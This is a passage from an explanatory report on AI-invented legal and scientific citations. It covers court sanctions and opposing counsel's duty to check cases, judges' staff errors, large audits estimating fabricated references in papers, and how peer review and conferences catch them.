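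An opponent who misses the fakes may have to pay their own legal fees. In *Noland*, the judges found the fabrications themselves, and the defendants asked the court to make Mostafavi's client pay all their legal fees for the appeal. The court refused, first because the defendants had not alerted it to the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only from its order. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) treated this refusal as the unusual part of the decision, and lawyers have since cited it as a warning to read the other side's cases.

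The warning is a little weaker than it sounds, because the court also denied the defendants their fees for failing to file a statement of what those fees were. They might have got nothing even if they had spotted every fake. They won the appeal, but might have won sooner if they had pointed out the fakes. The judges wrote that the fabrications would have justified dismissing the appeal, but they decided it on the merits, partly because the defendants had responded on the merits.

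The judges in *Landberg v. City of New York* criticised opposing counsel more directly. Judith Landberg had tripped on bricks pushed up by tree roots, and sued the city and the owner of the property beside the sidewalk. She lost and appealed. While preparing for the hearing on 20 May 2026, the appeal judges noticed that her lawyer, Michael Sanders, had filed a brief citing at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious. Ten other citations seemed to misrepresent the law.

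404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist* quotes much of the hearing, which the court streamed. Hector LaSalle, the presiding justice, said that after reading Sanders's brief he had expected the other side's papers to mention the problem. The property owner's lawyer said he had not noticed that a legal principle in the brief was wrong. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but had concentrated on whether the city had received written notice of the defect, and that the rest "was not our issue".

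Flanagan (2026) reports in *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* that in June the court sanctioned Sanders and his firm, and criticised the two opposing lawyers in writing but did not penalise them. The city's lawyer had been honest about her incentives. The city had a separate defence, so it would have gained little by paying her to look up cases on another point.

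### Should lawyers have to check the other side's citations?

UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that lawyers ordinarily must report another lawyer's substantial misconduct if they know of it, but have no duty to investigate every filing. New York's new court rule on AI similarly leaves checking to the person who prepares the filing. Its suggested wording, which individual judges can adopt, requires anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a filing to make sure that the filing contains no fictitious cases.

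Some judges already expect lawyers to check the cases their opponents cite. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, Judge Laurie Miller discovered invented cases only after the hearing. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not looked up the citations. Miller wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense" and that answering an argument includes a basic check of the cases behind it. If the lawyer had done that check, she could have known at the hearing which cases were fake. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, warned in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that undetected errors could produce a result the law does not support. In *Landberg*, *Nuvola* and *Elizondo*, the judges criticized the opposing lawyers but did not sanction them.

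The main argument against a duty to check the other side's citations is cost. Reason's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* points out that many citations support side issues that nobody disputes, so a lawyer has little reason to track them down. Westlaw has a tool that checks a whole brief at once, but somebody still has to examine each problem it flags, rule out a typing error and write up the result, and the client pays for that work. Fee awards help only when the lawyer finds a fake. If a lawyer checks 50 honest briefs, the clients pay for work that careless filers in other lawsuits made necessary.

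Both sides of this debate agree that a lawyer should read any case that is critical to the opponent's argument, but they disagree about the opponent's other citations. Confirming that those cases exist would be much less work than reading them, at least for a lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw. This check would have exposed the three fictitious cases in *Landberg* but not the ten misrepresentations. It seems reasonable to expect a professional to do it. Punishing lawyers who don't is harder to justify, since the opponent caused the problem and was supposed to prevent it.

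A duty of this kind also relies on the opponent being more careful than the filer. Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, told lawyers in one case that she expected all parties to flag AI misuse. In a separate dispute over unpaid legal fees, she found that the lawyers on both sides had cited nonexistent cases. She disqualified all four lawyers, according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*.

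### Judges and their staff

Checking citations helps a judge avoid an embarrassing ruling that an appeal court may undo, but it takes time from other cases. Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo is among the busiest in the country, wrote that it had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". She had just dealt with a brief in which the only real case was one the other side had supplied.

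Miller caught the fakes in *Nuvola* by what she called the old-fashioned method. She looked up the key cases the lawyers cited and read them to see whether she agreed with the lawyers' interpretation. Judges do this to decide the dispute, so it catches fakes without a separate check. But it covers only the cases that seem important, so an invented citation on a side issue could easily go unnoticed.

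Judges' own staff can introduce errors too. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, each withdrew a ruling. Both later told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. Particle News' *Federal judges admit staff used AI in error-filled orders, pledge new safeguards* adds that Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity and that an intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT without permission. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither ruling had gone through the judge's usual review.

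The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists some of the faults in the rulings, which misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants. Looking up the cited cases would have caught none of these. The lawyers in the two lawsuits noticed such errors and told the judges, so the parties were checking the court instead of each other.

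Neals has since banned his staff from drafting opinions with AI and set up several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of each draft, with a printed copy of every cited case attached. The printing rule is good because it makes somebody fetch each decision, provided that the copies come from a case-law database. In *Mata*, ChatGPT had written six of the copies that the lawyers produced.

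The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. The office declined to share the text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, so outsiders could not tell whether the guidance required judges' staff to look up citations.

### When an invented case reaches a ruling

Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, saying that her husband, Sufyan Esaam, had not tried hard enough to find her before using a public notice to inform her of the lawsuit. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The judge rejected Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of them.

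In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeals court that Lynch appeared to have prepared the order, though the court made no finding about how the cases got into it. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. This saves time, but a judge who signs without checking makes one side's citations part of the court's own reasoning.

Shahid caught the fakes and pointed them out in her appeal. This mattered more than usual because the appeals court had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, appeal judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law, and they cannot review its findings on the evidence. Watkins held that the invented cases rebutted the presumption. The court set the order aside in June 2025 and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Lynch had answered Shahid's appeal with 15 citations, seven to fictitious cases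 and four to real cases about something else.

Appeal courts have a particularly strong reason to check citations because their published opinions bind lower courts, so an invented case in one could spread. Some have caught fakes without help from the parties, as in *Noland* and *Landberg*. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Seventh Circuit found that about half of the cases in a brief did not exist or came from a different court than the one cited. The work is considerable, as the *Noland* judges had to search for the missing authorities and then research the legal questions without useful help from Mostafavi's side.

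An invented case would be harder to discover if an appeal court missed it, because few lawsuits go any further and nobody is likely to have a professional reason to reread the briefs.

### More citations to check

The amount of checking depends on how often chatbots invent cases and how many cases they cite. Liu and colleagues at Princeton measured both by giving the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw.

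About 25% of the early GPT-3.5 models' citations were invented or mismatched. The share fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A difference as large as that between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o release would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best earlier model exaggerates the rise somewhat, but probably doesn't account for all of it. Whether the rise is a trend is less clear, since GPT-5.1 could have been one bad release. The newest model in the experiment dates from late 2025, so the figures don't describe the models lawyers use now.

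For the person checking, the risk per brief matters more than the risk per citation. Suppose a brief contains 20 citations, each with the same independent chance of being bad. At GPT-3.5's rate of 25%, nearly every brief would contain at least one bad citation. At 6.57%, about 74% of briefs would, and at 1.23%, about 22%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower these shares. At the lowest rate, a lawyer could find several clean briefs in a row and conclude that checking is a waste of time.

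Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. Other decisions had cited the typical GPT-3.5 case more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. An obscure case may fit the argument better than a landmark, but a judge is less likely to know it, and free databases are less likely to contain it. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to lead to more filings. They say lawyers, clerks and judges still do most checking by hand, though they think software could help clerks screen incoming documents.

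### Who can afford to look a case up?

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no single free source has all of them. PACER, the federal courts' official system, charges by the page. Liu and colleagues report that commercial services routinely charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether a decision has since been overruled.

Gaps in a case database can make a real case look invented. When Liu and colleagues looked up citations from their test material in CourtListener, 132 genuine ones returned nothing. A lawyer with Westlaw can check in a minute whether such a case exists, but someone without it may be unable to tell a missing case from a fake one.

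Checking a citation is simpler in Canada, where the law societies maintain CanLII, a free database that covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In 2025 an Ontario tribunal said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, a search on CourtListener isn't always enough.

Canadian lawyers have filed invented citations despite having free access to case law. Wilbur mentions *Reddy v. Saroya*, in which Alberta's appeal court held a Calgary lawyer responsible for hallucinated citations in a brief drafted by an outside contractor. American lawyers with full subscriptions make the same mistake, as Sullivan & Cromwell did. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for most of the lawyers' failures.

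That explanation fits self-represented litigants better, although many of them also don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. A free search would expose many fakes if they knew to try it. Liu and colleagues worry that, for those who do know, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky than using AI if safe use requires a paid database and a mistake can bring a heavy sanction. AI would then have done little for the people least able to afford a lawyer.

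Some judges take into account whether the person who cited an invented case is a lawyer. A few weeks before *Landberg*, the same New York court fined a father in a custody dispute $250 for citing one nonexistent case. He was representing himself and had admitted the mistake. Sanders had to pay $8,000, and Flanagan quotes the court's explanation that he was "a trained attorney with access to legal research materials, including Westlaw".

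## How many scientific papers cite work that does not exist?

Invented citations are easier to count in scientific papers than in court filings because researchers can download millions of papers and look up the cited titles by computer, including those no reader ever questioned. Two teams published audits on this scale in May 2026, both using PubMed Central, a free library of biomedical papers. One team estimated that 0.27% of recent references were invented. The other team's totals work out to about 0.004%, roughly 65 times less.

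The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams examined different references over different periods and defined "invented" differently.

### Most unmatched references are real

İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked the 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and could not match 17% of them to any publication. But by İlter's own classification, 78.5% of the unmatched references were real papers whose details were garbled when software extracted the text from a PDF. Another 16.4% had a DOI that did not resolve, sometimes because the software had cut it short. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the indexes, and İlter relied on a similarity score to identify these.

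Indexes also miss real works, such as reports, theses and articles in small journals that don't publish in English. A study that treats every failed search as an invented reference will mostly count references to real works.

### Counting the rise above the old level

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers written between 2020 and August 2025. The papers were preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a random 10% of recent journal articles in PubMed Central. A program searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then in Google Scholar, allowing for small differences in spelling.

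Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a small and fairly stable share of titles matched nothing. Zhao and colleagues take that share as the normal level of typing errors and indexing gaps, and they attribute any later rise to language models. In simplified form:

> invented references in a month = references that month × (share unmatched that month − share unmatched in November 2022)

In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also hold constant the mix of journals and conferences that authors cite, so the estimate should not rise just because authors cite a badly indexed journal more often. The estimate excludes references without a title, which make up 18.2% of the total.

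Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, by comparing deaths that week with the usual number. They can be confident that hundreds of people died of the heat without knowing which ones. If 0.2% of references matched nothing before ChatGPT and 0.5% match nothing now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.3%. Any given unmatched reference then has a 60% chance of being invented, so accusations based on that evidence alone would be wrong 40% of the time.

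In August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. SSRN, which covers social science and law, has by far the highest rate but the least data. It offers no bulk access to full papers, so the researchers relied on the references that Crossref holds. At a rate of 1.91%, their estimate of 767 invented SSRN references that month implies only about 40,000 usable references, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

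Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, though "roughly 150,000" would be fairer. Their data stop in August, so they estimated the last four months from a fitted growth curve. Nearly two thirds of August's total came from PubMed Central, where they had examined only a tenth of the papers.

The method depends on the normal level of errors staying the same. If real references became harder to match after 2022, it would count some of them as invented. For example, an index may not list very new papers yet, although the Google Scholar search should find many of them. Other errors make the estimate too low, such as counting a reference with a real title and made-up authors as a match. Zhao and colleagues think their figures are very likely a lower bound.

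### Looking for individual fakes

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, searched for individual invented references in 2.5 million open-access papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and mid-February 2026.

PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, gives each paper it lists a number called a PMID. Of the 125.6 million references, 97.1 million included one. For each of these, a program fetched the PubMed record with that number and compared it with the reference. When the two didn't match, filters removed garbled text, and a language model set aside references that looked like sloppy versions of real titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining references, and the researchers counted those found in none of them as fabricated.

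This left 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts. Their results put its precision, the share of flagged references that were actually invented, at 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms. The test did not measure how many invented references the program missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

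### Why one rate is 65 times the other

Timing explains some of the difference. The 0.004% is an average over three years, much of which came before the sharpest rise. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so this comes to 0.013% of references. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for August 2025 is still about 20 times higher.

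The requirement for a PMID probably explains most of the remaining gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID, so a reference to one could get into the audit only if it had been given a number, for example by a chatbot that made one up or by a publisher's software that linked the reference to the nearest real title. Other invented references ended up among the 23% that Topaz and colleagues excluded, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. If slightly more than 1% of those excluded references were invented, the overall rate in late 2025 would reach 0.27%, which would close the gap. This calculation is rough, because Zhao and colleagues leave non-academic sources out of their total.

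The teams also differ on what counts as an invented reference. Topaz and colleagues classed a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as an error because they judged it to be a loose version of a real, much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. Zhao and colleagues' title matching would probably not have linked it to the real paper. People shortened titles before 2022 too, so the earlier level of errors allows for some of these cases. But if language models garble real titles more often than people do, the extra cases raise Zhao and colleagues' count and not Topaz and colleagues'.

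A smaller investigation suggests that the Lancet figures are too low. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) and their colleagues at *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of all the publications ranked, about seven times the share Topaz and colleagues found for the same year.

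The journalists estimated from their sample that more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million publications cite work that does not exist. The sample took equal numbers from five large publishers, so it may not represent the rest of the literature. The estimate could also be too low, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true rate of invented references, but the Lancet audit is better evidence that particular references are fake.

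### What the conference studies add

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology. It found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

A program first flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers then searched for the suspicious references. They found invented references in only 295 papers, or one in ten. About 5% of the papers with a single flagged reference contained a fake, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Parsing errors seldom affect several references in the same list, so several flagged references are much stronger evidence than one.

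*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The team's program flagged suspect references, and 16 researchers took about a month to check 2,530 of them. They confirmed untraceable or seriously wrong references in 1.07% of the papers. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

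The rate at the same conferences before the jump was already more than half the 2025 rate, which is a reason not to blame chatbots for all of it. Sixteen papers cited one real AI paper under the same wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to a probable error in a website's "cite" button.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest figure, based on running a program called RefChecker on accepted papers from four conferences. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero had found 100 invented references at the same NeurIPS, but in only 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted.

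Russinovich and colleagues, who used RefChecker, also count references to real papers if the list of authors is substantially wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues look only at titles. False alarms may also add to the RefChecker count. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested the tool on 104 references they had checked by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Some of those flags were for minor faults that the conference study deliberately ignored, so its own error rate must be far lower.

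Even a low error rate matters when papers have long reference lists. If a program wrongly flagged just 0.9% of real references, about one in twenty papers with 40 references would have two or more false alarms by chance. False alarms alone would not explain the increases that Russinovich and colleagues saw at several conferences after ChatGPT appeared, but they could inflate the measured rates.

These results look more alike when converted to shares of references. The figures from Xu and colleagues imply about 0.05% of references were bad in 2025. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had found one fake, so their result implies at least 0.06%. At NeurIPS, one paper in twenty had two bad references out of about 40, which implies at least 0.25%. That is not far from the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. The figures are lower in the studies where people, rather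 than software, made the final decision. People remove false alarms, but they check only the references that a program has already flagged.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues looked at the much smaller field of computing education. They found 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained at least one.

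The numbers are small enough for a few careless authors to change the trend, and one paper at another conference contained seven of the 30. The search was also narrow. About 74,000 references did not match the records of the ACM, the computing society that publishes these conferences' papers. The researchers followed up only the 904 attributed to a computing-education venue, so they would have missed an invented psychology paper.

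Thirteen of the 30 references were invented outright. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least some of the authors. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a real 2023 paper about AI code generation, but named three prominent researchers who had not written it. In the terms used here, that is a mismatched citation. Whether it adds to the count depends on the study:

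| Study | References examined | Final decision | Does a real title with false authors count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Academic references with a title | Program, minus the old error level | No |
| Topaz and colleagues | Those with a PMID | Program | No |
| Sakai and colleagues | Mainly those that mention arXiv or an ACL conference | People | Only if another main detail is also wrong |
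| Xu and colleagues | Those with a title | People | No |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Those that look like academic papers | Program | Yes |
| Denny and colleagues | Those that match an ACM record or cite a computing-education venue | People | Yes |

### Who cites invented work?

Most of the affected papers contain only one or two invented references, as did 91% of those in the Lancet audit. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing grew by between 1.4 and 7.4 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share in which at least half matched nothing grew by less than 0.2 points, except on SSRN, where it grew by two points.

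CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one extreme case, a cancer-journal article about a type of urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. Each fake reference fitted the narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. But removing every paper like this would leave most of the problem.

Topaz and colleagues found 57% more invented references per paper in review articles, which summarise earlier research, than in other papers. This is worrying because doctors rely on reviews. However, reviews usually have longer reference lists, and so more chances to include a fake, so the difference doesn't show that their authors are more careless.

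Small teams and solo authors have higher rates of invented references than large teams. Zhao and colleagues also studied experience by pairing each paper containing unmatched references with another from the same month and field, and counting how many papers each last-named author had published before 2023. After allowing for ordinary matching errors, they estimate that last-named authors on papers with invented references had 62% fewer earlier papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv and 73% fewer on SSRN. In PubMed Central the difference was only 27%.

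A newcomer knows fewer of the papers in a field and is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist. In a larger team, someone else might notice. The study doesn't test either explanation.

By 2025 the less experienced group had caught up. Their output had grown about two to three times as much as the comparison authors' on the preprint sites, and 1.3 times as much in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help inexperienced researchers write more papers, including inaccurate ones. That may be so, but someone who began a research career in 2023 would show much the same pattern without AI, with no papers before that year and a normal number by 2025.

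### How much of this is AI?

None of the large audits observed anyone using a chatbot, so the link to AI rests on several kinds of indirect evidence. The most obvious is timing. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so papers written with the first popular chatbots would have appeared from about mid-2024, when the rise became steep. But the steep rise on arXiv also came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, even though preprints go online almost at once. Zhao and colleagues think the delay reflects the later arrival of tools that search the web and assemble reference lists by themselves. If they are right, access to search made the problem worse by encouraging people to leave the whole task to these tools.

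The study also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 127,182 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had higher rates of invented references. The correlation was 0.441, so AI use, as measured by the detector, accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those rates between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern.

This is only a correlation. The detector can make mistakes, and an AI-polished abstract is weak evidence of where the references came from. A researcher who writes English as a second language might use a chatbot for every sentence and still look up each source. Hurried authors might both rely on chatbots and carelessly copy references from other papers.

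The names in the invented references are another clue that a language model produced them. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the names to real researchers, who had on average 69% more publications than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. A model filling in a familiar pattern would be likely to use names it has often seen. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent researchers, perhaps because a chatbot suggested those too.

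Occasionally an author explains how an invented citation got into a paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed it as published in *Nature*. One of the article's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to look for references, and that this was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

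Another possible cause is paper mills, businesses that sell places on the author lists of low-quality or fraudulent papers. Topaz and colleagues found the same two people listed as authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 invented references on subjects as far from surgery as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. The team also mentions changes to the library's selection of journals as a possible cause. Adding weaker journals could raise the rate even if no author behaved differently.

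Paper mills can use chatbots too, so mills and language models are not really competing explanations. Whether a fake reference comes from a mill or an honest author matters mainly for deciding what to do about it, because a warning to check references might help an honest author but would not stop a business that sells fake papers. Maxim Topaz told Retraction Watch that in many of the papers with one or two invented references, the fakes are probably honest mistakes by authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them. The spread of fakes across so many papers fits that explanation, but nobody has measured how many come from mills.

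## Why did peer review miss invented references, and what catches them now?

If an author copies an invented reference from a chatbot without looking it up, other people can still catch it. Moderators screen papers before a preprint server posts them. At journals and conferences, reviewers, usually unpaid researchers from the same field, read each paper and recommend whether to publish it. Reviewers at NeurIPS should have been more alert than most, since many papers there are about language models.

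### A hundred fakes at NeurIPS

GPTZero, the Canadian company that found the 100 bad references in 53 NeurIPS papers, sells AI-detection software. It ran its reference checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers the conference accepted in 2025, and its staff also checked all 100 references by hand. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper, and NeurIPS had accepted only about a quarter of its submissions.

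Reviewers could have caught the worst of the invented references without a database. Two give the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Three in another paper have arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX", apparently as a placeholder. That paper has 13 invented references, more than any other, while 49 of the 53 papers have only one or two.

GPTZero profits if conferences decide they need a reference checker, and its own staff confirmed the findings. But the list gives each reference in full with the reason for doubting it, so anyone can repeat the search. A few entries are mismatched rather than invented. One combines a real paper's title with another real paper's authors, year and venue.

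Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, classified all 100. In 66, nothing matched a real work. Another 27 mixed real and false details, and four gave a link or arXiv number that led to the wrong paper. Two were the unfilled "Firstname Lastname" templates, and the last had a plausible title under the name of someone who may be a real researcher.

Ansari also reports that all 100 references were wrong in at least two ways, and argues that this helped them get past the reviewers. A busy reviewer might check whether the title suits the topic, the names look familiar or the link works, and a fake can pass any of these checks. By Ansari's count, 33 of the 100 had a link or number that led to a real but unrelated paper. The explanation is plausible, but the 100% figure is not much of a finding, because Ansari's method gave every reference both a main fault and a second one. For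 63 of them, the second fault was a made-up title that sounded right for the field, and most references that a chatbot invents have such a title.

### What reviewers are asked to do

The NeurIPS board said in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Flagging a reference that looks odd takes much less work than looking up every reference. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to focus on scientific content and clarity and to comment on the technical work. The handbook's advice on writing a review does not mention looking up references.

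Peer reviewers have practical reasons not to look up every reference. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. If each had 40 references and each reference took a minute to look up, checking them all once would take more than 14,000 hours. Most reviewers would also find nothing. If one paper in a hundred contains a fake, a reviewer who checks every reference in five papers has a 95% chance of finding none.

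Reviewers also have less to gain than a lawyer who catches the other side's invented case. Nobody pays them for finding a fake, and each can assume that another reviewer has checked. Software would make checking references quicker, but NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing a submission with any language model it has not approved.

Reviewers do catch some invented references. The chairs of ACL, the language-technology conference, report that reviewers found many in submissions for 2026 and that the conference rejected those papers. GPTZero's list doesn't show how many the NeurIPS reviewers caught, because the company checked only accepted papers.

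A month earlier, GPTZero had checked papers still under review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It scanned 300 of about 20,000 submissions and published 50 confirmed fake references, one from each affected paper. Some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10, so they would almost certainly have been accepted.

Fifty papers out of 300 is one in six, far above the rates in the large audits. The 300 were probably not typical. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for any kind of violation. Authors withdrew another 5,042, and some may have done so because of their references, but probably not thousands.

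### How much gets through

Zhao and colleagues also measured what the existing checks stop. On arXiv, moderators use automated screening to help decide whether a submission is acceptable, but they do not systematically check reference lists.

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got onto the site. This is possible because the rejected manuscripts contain only a small share of all references. If that share is about 6%, a rate 4.5 times as high puts only about a fifth of the invented references in them. The moderators probably rejected these manuscripts because they were poor in other ways.

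Journals did no better. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The sample includes only papers that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any that were rejected over a fake reference and never published elsewhere. The estimate therefore shows that fakes in accepted papers are seldom corrected before publication, but it probably overstates the share of all fakes that get past journals.

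If every fake had to pass both checks, about 67% (78.8% × 85.3%) would reach a journal. This is only an illustration, because the first rate comes from arXiv and the second from bioRxiv, and the fakes that moderators miss may be harder or easier for a journal to catch than the average fake.

A journal's prestige is a poor guide to whether its references are real. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The lowest group had markedly more invented references and the highest had fewer. In the eight groups between them, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% and did not follow the ranking.

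One of the NeurIPS fakes also seems to have passed from a preprint into the published paper. Ansari found the reference, which cites a nonexistent 2022 paper on depth estimation, in both the conference paper and the first version of a preprint. The two are very likely versions of one work, since both have the unusual name NFL-BA and deal with the same technique. Ansari took them for different papers and suggested that a language model had learned the fake from the preprint. The authors corrected the reference in later versions of the preprint, but the fake remained in the conference paper.

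### After publication

Once a paper is published, someone has to come across the invented reference by chance. Retraction Watch reported that Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, found a long list of invented references in a Springer Nature journal. A colleague could not find two of the references in an article about mental health after bowel surgery and asked her for help. Waite opened the journal issues where the cited articles should have been and found different ones.

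In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, whose job was to check other people's submissions, published an editorial there on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references named articles that do not exist, or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details, found that their answers did not settle the matter and retracted the editorial on 12 November.

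Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, mentions two more retractions by Springer Nature, of a book on machine learning and a journal article. The publisher could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references, and 12 of the article's 14 reportedly did not exist.

In each of the three retracted works, more than a quarter of the references were bad. We can't infer much from these cases about what happens to an ordinary affected paper, which has only one or two fake references. The NeurIPS board announced no retractions in its statement about the 53 papers.

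Authors can also lose a position. Zhao and colleagues cite the case of a University of Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references.

### Conferences start looking references up

ICLR changed its method partway through its 2026 review. At first it relied on its area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a group of papers. It announced that it would use AI-text detectors to flag papers for the chairs to examine, and would act only if the chairs found concrete evidence such as an invented reference. ICLR treated such a reference as a violation of its code of ethics, and the penalty was desk rejection, in which the organisers refuse a paper without completing the normal review.

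This method finds papers that sound like a chatbot wrote them, but such papers can still have perfect references. So ICLR also ran software that extracted each submission's references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. According to ICLR (2026), area chairs went through the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the selection, then checked them all again. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with confirmed fake references and let authors appeal.

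ACL checked much later, after it had accepted papers for its 2026 conference and received the final versions. Software flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the references did not exist. They found over 100 papers with at least one such reference and rejected them all. The chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive then decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could not keep their place at the conference just by deleting the fake reference.

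ACL's chairs explain that the check came late because the final versions no longer had to be anonymous, which made it possible to run an automated system on them. But by then, reviewers had spent weeks on papers that the conference threw out over a fault software could have flagged on the first day.

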